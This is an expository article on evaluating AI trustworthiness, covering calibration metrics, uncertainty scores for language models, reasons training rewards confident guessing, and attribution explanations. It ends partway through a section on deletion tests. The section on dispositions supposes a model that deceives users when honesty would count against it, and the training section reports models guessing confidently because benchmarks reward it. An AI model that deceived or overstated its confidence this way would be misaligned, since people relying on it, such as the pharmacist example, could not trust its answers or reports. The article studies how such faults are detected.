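# Assessing the Trustworthiness of AI Systems: Uncertainty, Explanations, Behavioural Tests and Latent-Space Methods

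## What does it mean to assess whether an AI system is trustworthy?

Assessing the trustworthiness of an AI system means gathering evidence on whether people have good grounds to rely on it for a given purpose. The question predates chatbots and also applies to programs that sort X-rays or score loan applicants. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People now use them to answer questions, write software and act as agents that carry out tasks through other programs. These models are harder to assess because they write false text as fluently as true text. A fluent output that is false, or unsupported by the source it should rest on, is called a hallucination.

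### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is the degree to which an AI system merits reliance for a stated task and setting, whatever its users feel about it. It differs from both trust and reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) adopts John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is something the user does. In an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a physician relies on an AI system when she accepts its predictions.

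Trust and reliance can easily differ. An overworked physician may follow a system she distrusts, and a confident one may ignore a system she trusts. Failing to distinguish the two has also caused confusion in research. Scharowski and colleagues cite two experiments on explanations. One reported that explanations raised trust, and the other found no effect. However, the first measured how often people followed the model, while the second used a questionnaire, so the results need not conflict.

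Measuring people's trust in an AI system does not measure the system itself. According to *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023), trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) adds that people can trust a system too much or too little, and considers trust warranted when it accurately reflects the technology's trustworthiness. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also requires that the trust be caused by the system's trustworthiness with respect to some contract, meaning a particular thing the system should do. If a physician trusts an excellent scan-reading system because she likes its interface, her trust can be warranted under the first definition but not the second. The second is the better guide here, because she would have trusted a bad system with the same interface.

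*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that philosophy and psychology both treat trust and trustworthiness as dependent on context, so someone may reasonably trust a system for one task and not for another. The question "Is this model trustworthy?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task, which is another reason the contract matters.

Philosophers also dispute whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. People rely on a stool to hold their weight, but they do not feel betrayed when it breaks. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* holds that reliance alone is too thin a notion for AI, because users attribute intent to AI systems. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) finds broad agreement that people rely on artefacts as much as on other people, but no such agreement about trust. Assessing trustworthiness does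 not require settling this dispute, because trustworthiness in the sense above means only meriting reliance.

### Which properties count

Standards bodies break trustworthiness into a list of properties. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising, names seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable
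- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats the first as a necessary condition and draws it as the base for the others. It takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723, which calls an item reliable if it meets its requirements without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. The same standard defines accuracy as closeness to the true value, and robustness as the ability to maintain performance when circumstances vary.

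Research on trustworthiness has not followed that order of importance. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 241 articles at two AI-ethics conferences that used the word, and kept the 43 that applied the concept concretely. Transparency appeared as a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 of the 43, reliability in 3 and safety in 3. Some of that imbalance surely comes from the venues, one of which includes transparency in the name of its field. More worryingly, 34 of the 43 did not explicitly verify or validate what they had measured, and five of the remaining nine used surveys. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the field conflates measuring trust, a state of mind, with measuring the properties that would warrant it.

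*Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) extracts the dimensions that existing evaluation frameworks share, collects quantitative metrics for each, and maps these onto the stages of building and running a machine-learning system. This catalogue can help an assessor choose measurements, but not combine them into a single score. Mehrotra and colleagues see no ground truth for converting a given performance or explainability score into an amount of trustworthiness, and NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment, which a single trustworthiness number would hide.

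Two properties take up most of what follows: reliability and honesty. Reliability comes first because a system that fails at its task gains little from being transparent about it. Honesty is absent by name from NIST's seven. A system is honest to the extent that its statements agree with the information it holds, including information about its own uncertainty. For a language model this is a practical concern, since much of the evidence about it is text that it wrote: its stated confidence, its account of its reasoning, its report of what it did. (Laws and organisational rules add requirements of their own, which bear on whether a system goes into use.)

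### One answer, a class of tasks, a disposition

*Healthy Distrust in AI systems* distinguishes distrust of a system's performance in general from distrust of a particular instance. Assessment needs to make the same distinction, and also to consider the system's dispositions separately.

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions about drug doses and gets 950 right. This is evidence of how well it handles that class of questions, but it does not show whether the answer on a pharmacist's screen is correct. The 95% average may not even give her the right odds. If 900 of the questions concerned adults and the system got 891 of them right, then it got only 59 of the 100 questions about children right, and the average badly misleads anyone who treats children. Conversely, if she looks up one dose and confirms that the system's answer is correct, she learns very little about whether its next answer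 will be.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when certain conditions arise. A glass is fragile even while it is unbroken. Similarly, a model might tend to deceive its users when an honest report would count against it, yet answer every dose question correctly because those questions never create that condition. High accuracy is weak evidence against such a tendency, since a deceptive system may tell the truth nearly all the time. A false answer doesn't establish the tendency either, because honest systems also make mistakes.

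*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between behavioural properties, which an observer can define from inputs and outputs alone, and cognitive properties, which also depend on how the system decides. Deception is a cognitive property, because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words but differ in what the system represented as true when it produced them. Behavioural tests can still reveal deception, but the tester has to guess which conditions would bring it out.

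### How a language model produces an answer

Some methods of assessment use only the finished text, while others use quantities that arise on the way to it.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have several thousand entries, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, mixing in information from earlier positions. The vector a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state, or activation.

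After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These are the token probabilities. The software then picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. When the pick is random, the same question can yield different answers on different runs.

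A token probability is the chance that the model produces a particular next piece of text, not the chance that its answer is true. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model gives 0.6 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "The" and 0.05 to "Sydney". Most of the 0.3 probably leads to sentences such as "The capital is Canberra", which make the same claim, so 0.6 understates the probability that the model will answer Canberra. A model can also give 0.95 to a false word if its training text repeats a popular misconception.

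### Access, and four families of method

An assessor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, as an ordinary chatbot user does. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, which some commercial services provide to programmers. White-box access adds the hidden states and usually requires a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Developers therefore have white-box access, as does anyone who runs a model whose developer has published the weights, but a hospital that buys a service over the internet generally does not.

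Output-based uncertainty estimates assign a degree of risk to each answer. They can use token probabilities, which require grey-box access. With black-box access, an assessor can sample several answers and see how much they disagree, or ask the model to state in words or numbers how likely its answer is to be right (verbalised confidence).

An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output, given either in words or by marking the parts of the input that mattered. An explanation can be plausible but wrong, so researchers have built benchmarks for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Obtaining a written explanation requires only black-box access, but many methods that mark inputs use the model's internals.

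Behavioural tests assess a whole system by what it does across inputs, repeated runs and altered conditions, and they require only black-box access. They give the most direct evidence about performance on a class of tasks, and can reveal dispositions only to the extent that the tester can create the right circumstances.

Latent-space methods examine a model's hidden states as it runs. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier they train to predict some property, such as "this answer is wrong", from those states. Looking inside the system is appealing because the difference between a mistake and a lie may be found there. But a probe learns from labelled examples, and people usually decide which answers to label wrong by checking outputs, so this white-box evidence still depends on behavioural evidence for its labels.

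### Scoring the scores

Several of these methods give each answer a score, either a confidence that it is right or a risk that it is wrong. An assessor can judge these scores by two different criteria, and a method can meet one perfectly while failing the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Among all the answers to which a calibrated system gives 0.7, about 70% are right. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The assessor sorts answers into bins by confidence, say 0.6 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.8 and so on, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to its size:

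$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{correct}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. A perfect score is zero. The score depends somewhat on where the assessor sets the bin boundaries.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means the detector ranks every wrong answer as riskier than every right one.

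The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A system that gives 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

If a system gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.7, and seven are right, its confidence matches its accuracy, so the ECE is 0. There are 7 × 3 = 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. If instead five answers are right with a confidence of 0.99 and five are wrong with a confidence of 0.95, all 25 pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 1. However, the average confidence is 0.97, while only half the answers are right.

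| | Ten answers at 0.7, seven right | Five right at 0.99, five wrong at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Share correct | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| ECE (bins of width 0.1) | 0 | 0.47 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The pharmacist with the first set knows to expect three errors in ten but can't tell which answers to check. With the second set, if she takes the 0.95 scores literally, she expects one error in twenty among those answers, but all five are wrong. If she instead learns from past cases to accept only scores above 0.97, she catches every error. Poor calibration is often the easier fault to fix because someone with enough checked answers can relabel the scores, and any relabelling that keeps their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Relabelling can't help with the first set because all ten scores are the same, so she needs a different signal.

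Ten answers would be far too few to support such conclusions in practice, because a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time.

A detector can also get a high AUROC just by recognising the type of question, and larger samples do not fix this. Suppose a test mixes easy arithmetic, which the model always gets right, with obscure history, which it always gets wrong. A detector that only recognises the topic gets an AUROC of 1, but it may do no better than guessing on history questions where the model is sometimes right. Its score reflects the type of question, whereas the pharmacist wanted to know whether the one answer in front of her was correct.

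## How is a model's uncertainty estimated from its outputs?

A pharmacist who wants to know whether a particular answer is right needs a score for that answer, and the scores that take the least compute come from the model's own output. These scores all measure some kind of uncertainty, but not always uncertainty about whether the answer is right.

### Uncertainty in the question and in the model

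Statisticians separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy data or from a question with no single right answer, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. More data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes lack one hormone, insulin, so if a model's answers about which hormone is missing vary between insulin and cortisol, the variation reflects epistemic uncertainty. Type 2 diabetes has several standard drugs, so a model that names metformin on one run and a sulfonylurea on the next may have only aleatoric uncertainty.

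Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's distribution. Tomov and colleagues split the total uncertainty, measured as the cross-entropy between the two, into two terms:

$$\underbrace{CE(p^*,p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{KL(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true distribution. It is zero when only one answer is right and grows as more answers share the probability. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. When only one answer is right, it reduces to $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. A model that gives the right answer, insulin, a probability of 0.9 therefore has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.11, and a model that gives it 0.1 has 2.30. In practice, $p^*$ is unknown, so a method has to estimate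 the epistemic term from something else.

### Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

The earliest methods for neural networks dealt with classifiers, such as a program that sorts X-rays. A classifier's softmax produces probabilities for any image, including one unlike everything in its training data, so a high probability alone is weak evidence that the prediction is correct. Bayesian methods address this by treating the network's weights as uncertain. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and if they give different predictions for a new X-ray, the training data don't determine the answer.

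Nobody can run every plausible setting of a large network, so researchers approximate. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani's Monte Carlo dropout (2016) runs one network many times, with a different random set of its units switched off each time. Deep ensembles (2017) train several networks from different random starting points. Either way, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights:

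$$MI = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ networks. Suppose two networks each give an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a fracture. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.69, as does their average, so the mutual information is zero. Both predictions indicate that the image is unclear. If one network instead gives a 100% chance of a fracture and the other gives 0%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 0.69.

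This takes a lot of compute for language models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies both dropout and deep ensembles as methods that need white-box access and full training. Some ensembles reduce the compute by fine-tuning small sets of additional weights, but they still require access to the model itself. Most methods for language models therefore use only the outputs of a single model.

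### Token probabilities and P(True)

With grey-box access, the simplest score is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, its sequence likelihood. Long answers do badly on this score, since ten tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, the same as a single token at 0.35. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the $n$ tokens:

$$PPL = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

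A perplexity of 1 means certainty at every token. The ten-token answer has a perplexity of 1.11 and the single token 2.86. But averaging can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence states a drug dose, and 19 of its tokens have a probability of 0.99 while the number itself has 0.2. The sentence's perplexity is about 1.09, lower than the ten-token answer's, even though the dose is little more than a guess.

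Unlike both of these scores, which rate the wording of an answer, P(True) estimates how likely the answer is to be true. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of the token "True", rescaled so that the probabilities of the two options add up to 1. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2022. It requires one short extra query.

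Token probabilities are also harder to use as a measure of confidence in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to measure token probabilities alongside stated confidence, but found that written reasoning biases the probabilities. Once the reasoning contains "therefore the answer is C", the model assigns a high probability to C as the next answer token even if the reasoning was unsound, because it is mostly copying its own conclusion.

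### Stated confidence

Michael and colleagues tested how well verbalised confidence matches accuracy in a study with preregistered analyses. The study covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025, of which five were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) and six were chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). Across six question sets, the models' verbalised confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%.

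One of the six sets, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. It gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to guess their age at death and state the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables supply the true probability for each guess. For the hardest version, which requires a guess within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For the easiest, which allows 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%.

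Models' stated confidence moves in the right direction as task difficulty changes, but not far enough. Psychologists have long found the same hard–easy effect in people, and Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. A single figure for a model's overconfidence therefore depends heavily on how hard the test was, and enough easy questions can make an overconfident model look calibrated.

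The reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the chat models. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48 for the chat models, and their average calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst of the 11 models, with an average stated confidence of 79.8% when the true average was 53.0%. But I would not credit the gap to reasoning alone, because the chat group includes smaller and older models. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that the life tables may have been in the training data, and a model that can recall them can do well with less judgment about its own limits.

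### Agreement among samples

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It returned 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. None of the dates looks suspicious on its own, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

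Self-consistency measures confidence by how often a model's answers to the same question agree. The assessor samples, say, ten answers and uses the share that match the most common one as the confidence in it. Longer texts need a finer check, because a biography may be right about a person's profession and wrong about their university. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, compares each sentence of an answer with other sampled answers to the same request. It gives a high risk score to sentences that the other samples don't support, assuming that invented details vary between runs.

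Comparing answers word by word would overstate disagreement, since differently worded answers can make the same claim. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures the spread of meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the random choice of tokens switched on.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second model usually judges this.
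3. Estimate the probability $p(c)$ of each group $c$, from the token probabilities of its answers or, with black-box access, from its share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose ten samples fall into three meanings, with six, three and one answers. Using shares of the samples,

$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

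The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Three equally common meanings would give 1.10 nats, and ten different meanings 2.30.

If all ten samples give the same false answer, there is one group with probability 1, and the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$, the lowest possible score. A popular misconception can easily produce this result. In a milder case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it returned 2 or 3 in all ten trials. With only two meanings, the entropy is at most 0.69 nats, so these ten answers score as safer than the 6–3–1 split, even though all of them are wrong.

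*Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses such cases to argue that most current uncertainty methods are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms", which measure whether answers agree with one another and not whether they are correct. That description is right, but the scores are still useful, because disagreement on a question with one right answer guarantees that some samples are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, and the pharmacist should not treat a score of zero as confirmation that the answer is correct. *The DECK Taxonomy* sorts hallucinations by whether samples agree and whether token probabilities are high, and reports that each of the four resulting types needs a different combination of detectors. When the samples agree on a falsehood and the token probabilities are high, neither signal reveals the error, and the assessor needs another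 check, such as a second model acting as judge.

Farquhar and colleagues made semantic entropy widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. It is now a standard baseline that newer methods often beat. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. Two methods that replace semantic entropy's all-or-nothing groups with graded similarities between pairs of answers did best overall, but the ranking changed with the task and whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

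All sampling methods need extra compute to generate additional answers. Some researchers avoid this by training probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, drew 20 extra samples per question, and their results suggest that sampling is often not worth the added compute. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.895, while the best of three sampling methods reached 0.653. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options, sampling did better, with 0.769 against 0.632 for stated confidence. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same reversal. This is probably because a model often repeats the same wrong answer when choosing among four options, but gives varying wrong answers when it has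 to invent a date or a name.

Mbacke and colleagues also trained a small classifier on both kinds of score, together with the model's record on the 20 most similar past questions. Its AUROC for GPT-4.1 was 0.911 on SciQ and 0.782 on SimpleQA, slightly above the better single score in each case. Someone with checked answers from their own task can therefore combine the two scores instead of choosing one. They can also use those answers to correct much of the miscalibration. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, adjusting GPT-4.1's stated confidences with a single fitted number cut the calibration error from 0.322 to 0.016. On SimpleQA, the same adjustment cut it only from 0.325 to 0.183.

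### Does the score respond to the answer?

A detector can get a high AUROC just by recognising the type of question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) use a simulation to show that such a detector can also be well calibrated. They gave each imaginary question a chance of being answered correctly, generated ten answers that were right at that rate, and used that chance as the score for all ten. This estimator had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it could not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

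Xia and colleagues therefore added three tests, none of which requires knowing the right answer:

- Robustness: the score should stay the same when the instruction changes wording and the answer does not change.
- Stability: answers with the same meaning should get the same score.
- Sensitivity: answers with different meanings should get different scores.

They applied these to ten methods and 11 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families, with 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. To measure robustness, they tried ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence scores, so 0.95 means that a score typically varies by about five percentage points.

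Nearly every method passed the robustness and stability tests, but most failed the sensitivity test. On SciQ, verbalised confidence scored 0.99 for robustness, 1.00 for stability and 0.03 for sensitivity, while P(True) scored 0.95, 0.97 and 0.18. A model that states 90% for everything would score 1.00 for both robustness and stability, so verbalised confidence's scores on those tests are less impressive than they look. Xia and colleagues suggest that methods closer to the generated answer respond to it more, which fits the better sensitivity of P(True) and sequence likelihood.

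The tests varied only the instruction, not the question, so a user who rephrases the question may see larger changes in confidence. Low sensitivity is not always a fault, because two different wrong answers both deserve low confidence. The tests also leave out self-consistency and semantic entropy, because the tests themselves compare several samples.

### Questions with several answers, and unclear questions

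Most tests of these methods use questions with exactly one right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that, on such questions, high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy makes low epistemic uncertainty likely if the model is accurate on average, but does not guarantee it, as the repeated false answer showed.

With several right answers, even the first guarantee no longer holds. If the question behind the 6–3–1 split has three right answers and these are their true proportions, the model's distribution is perfect and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only the meaning sampled once is right, its epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. The semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that, in general, no function of the model's distribution alone can distinguish such cases. Ensembles don't solve the problem either, because their mutual information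 is at its maximum when every member is certain of a different answer, even though the average of their distributions may match the true one exactly.

Two datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, were built to test this, with the true proportions estimated from how often facts appear together in text. For the question about one essential component of the fire triangle, the estimates are 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. Existing methods fell to near-random performance on these datasets. Judging models against these proportions is open to question, though. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right, so someone who needs one correct component has no problem to detect, but the model's distribution is as far from the true proportions as the measure allows.

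*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closer to that person's needs, because it counts any valid answer as correct. The paper also separates questions with several valid answers from unclear questions, since a model should ask the user when a question is unclear and look the answer up when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The dataset has 539 groups of three related questions, 1,617 in all. In each group, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several ("name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks the context needed to answer it, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification.

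They tested 16 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Their measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It discards answers from the riskiest down and compares how fast the quality of the remaining answers improves with the best possible order. A perfect order scores 1 and a random order 0. These are the averages over the five models for four of the methods:

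| Method | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

The drops occur because estimated uncertainty is too high when a question has several valid answers and too low when the question is unclear. If a question has four equally good answers, a well-informed model may give each a probability of 0.25, so a score based on token probabilities doesn't distinguish any of them from a poor guess. When questions were unclear, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it consistently, so both the token probabilities and the agreement among samples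 indicated low uncertainty.

These scores are well above chance, whereas Tomov and colleagues found near-random performance. Part of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured performance, since a method can still pick out plainly wrong answers when it no longer captures how the right ones should be distributed. The averages for verbalised confidence also hide large differences between models. On questions with one right answer, it scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures may understate what current systems can do, because Goloburda and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which did best at stating confidence on LifeEval.

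### Why training can reward overconfidence

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, argue that confident errors follow from how developers train and score models. Their argument has one part for each stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose someone has to sort statements into valid ones and errors, half of each. A language model can do this job if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Any mistakes in this sorting put a floor under the model's errors when it writes text itself:

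$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid statements and errors, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. Birthdays show why the lower bound on the error rate can be high. No pattern connects a name to a date, so a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones for people missing from its training data. Each person also has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

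A model could avoid all these errors by replying "I don't know", and post-training, the second stage, could teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues think that benchmark scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

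Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 75 right, and abstains on the other 20. Model B gives the same 80 answers, guesses on the rest and gets three of those right. B wins by 78 to 75, with 22 false answers to A's five. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering then has a positive expected score only if

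$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t$$

At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is three points. (The paper prints two, but its formula gives three.) A now scores 75 − 15 = 60, and B scores 78 − 66 = 12.

Benchmark scoring does reward confident guessing, but it is less clear how much of the overconfidence this explains. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. The plots fit their account, but they also fit a rival one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones during post-training. If so, a model could learn to answer confidently when uncertain even if every benchmark changed its scoring rules.

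Another reply is that no change in scoring could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Xu's result rules out a model that is right about everything, but not one that abstains whenever it would be wrong, because an abstention also fails to match the ground truth.

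Developers could also train models to abstain without waiting for benchmarks to change, by penalizing wrong answers in the post-training reward. Kalai and colleagues object that a model that abstains when uncertain would still rank below one that guesses on the leaderboards. That is a commercial obstacle, and a developer could accept the lower rank.

A harder problem is estimating $p$ accurately, which a model must do to abstain at the right times. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right at 34% when it is really 10%, roughly the gap on the hardest LifeEval questions. With a target of 0.3, the penalty is 0.43 points, so the model answers and loses about 0.29 points per question on average. Training could make it abstain more often, but if its estimates still don't separate hard questions from easy ones, it will also withhold correct answers.

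## What do explanations reveal, and how are they tested?

A pharmacist may suspect from a model's confidence score that a dose is wrong, but she can't use the score to find out how the model arrived at the dose. If she knew that the model had applied an adult dose to a child, she could reject the answer whatever its score. Explanations are supposed to provide this information. A feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, written reasoning is the text a model produces on the way to its answer, and a mechanistic account identifies the internal components that produced the output. Each kind of explanation has its own tests of faithfulness.

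### How attributions divide the credit

Suppose a hospital model estimates the risk of sepsis from a patient's temperature, blood pressure and cough. It gives 0.1 when everything is normal, 0.3 for fever alone, 0.2 for low blood pressure alone, and 0.8 for both together. A cough doesn't change the estimate. How much of the rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is due to the fever?

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows its answer from game theory. It adds the $n$ inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each input contributes when it arrives. The result is the input's Shapley value:

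$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[f(\text{inputs before } i,\ \text{plus } i) - f(\text{inputs before } i)\bigr]$$

Fever adds 0.2 if it comes before low blood pressure and 0.6 if it comes after, so its credit is the average, 0.4. Low blood pressure gets 0.3 and cough gets zero, and the three credits add up to the full rise of 0.7. Twenty inputs have over a million possible subsets, so the software usually samples them.

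Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in the same year, needs white-box access. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. This can mislead where the output has levelled off, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) illustrates with an S-shaped function. Take $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = 10$ the gradient is about 0.00005, although moving $x$ from 0 to 10 raised the output from 0.5 to almost 1. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

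$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of 0, this recovers the full rise of 0.5.

SHAP and integrated gradients both account for the whole change in a model's output, but they can split it differently between the variables. For $f = x_1 x_2^2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), SHAP gives each variable half the credit, while integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a third and $x_2$ two thirds. Both results are correct. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including these two, all fit a simple function to the model around an input, but differ in which surrounding cases they use and how they measure the fit. A question such as "How much is due to the fever?" therefore has no single answer until someone chooses a definition of credit.

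### Deletion tests and the cases they create

A deletion test removes inputs in the order of importance given by the explanation and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation ranked the important inputs first, the output falls early and its average is low. An insertion test starts with no inputs and adds them in the same order, so a high average indicates a good ranking.

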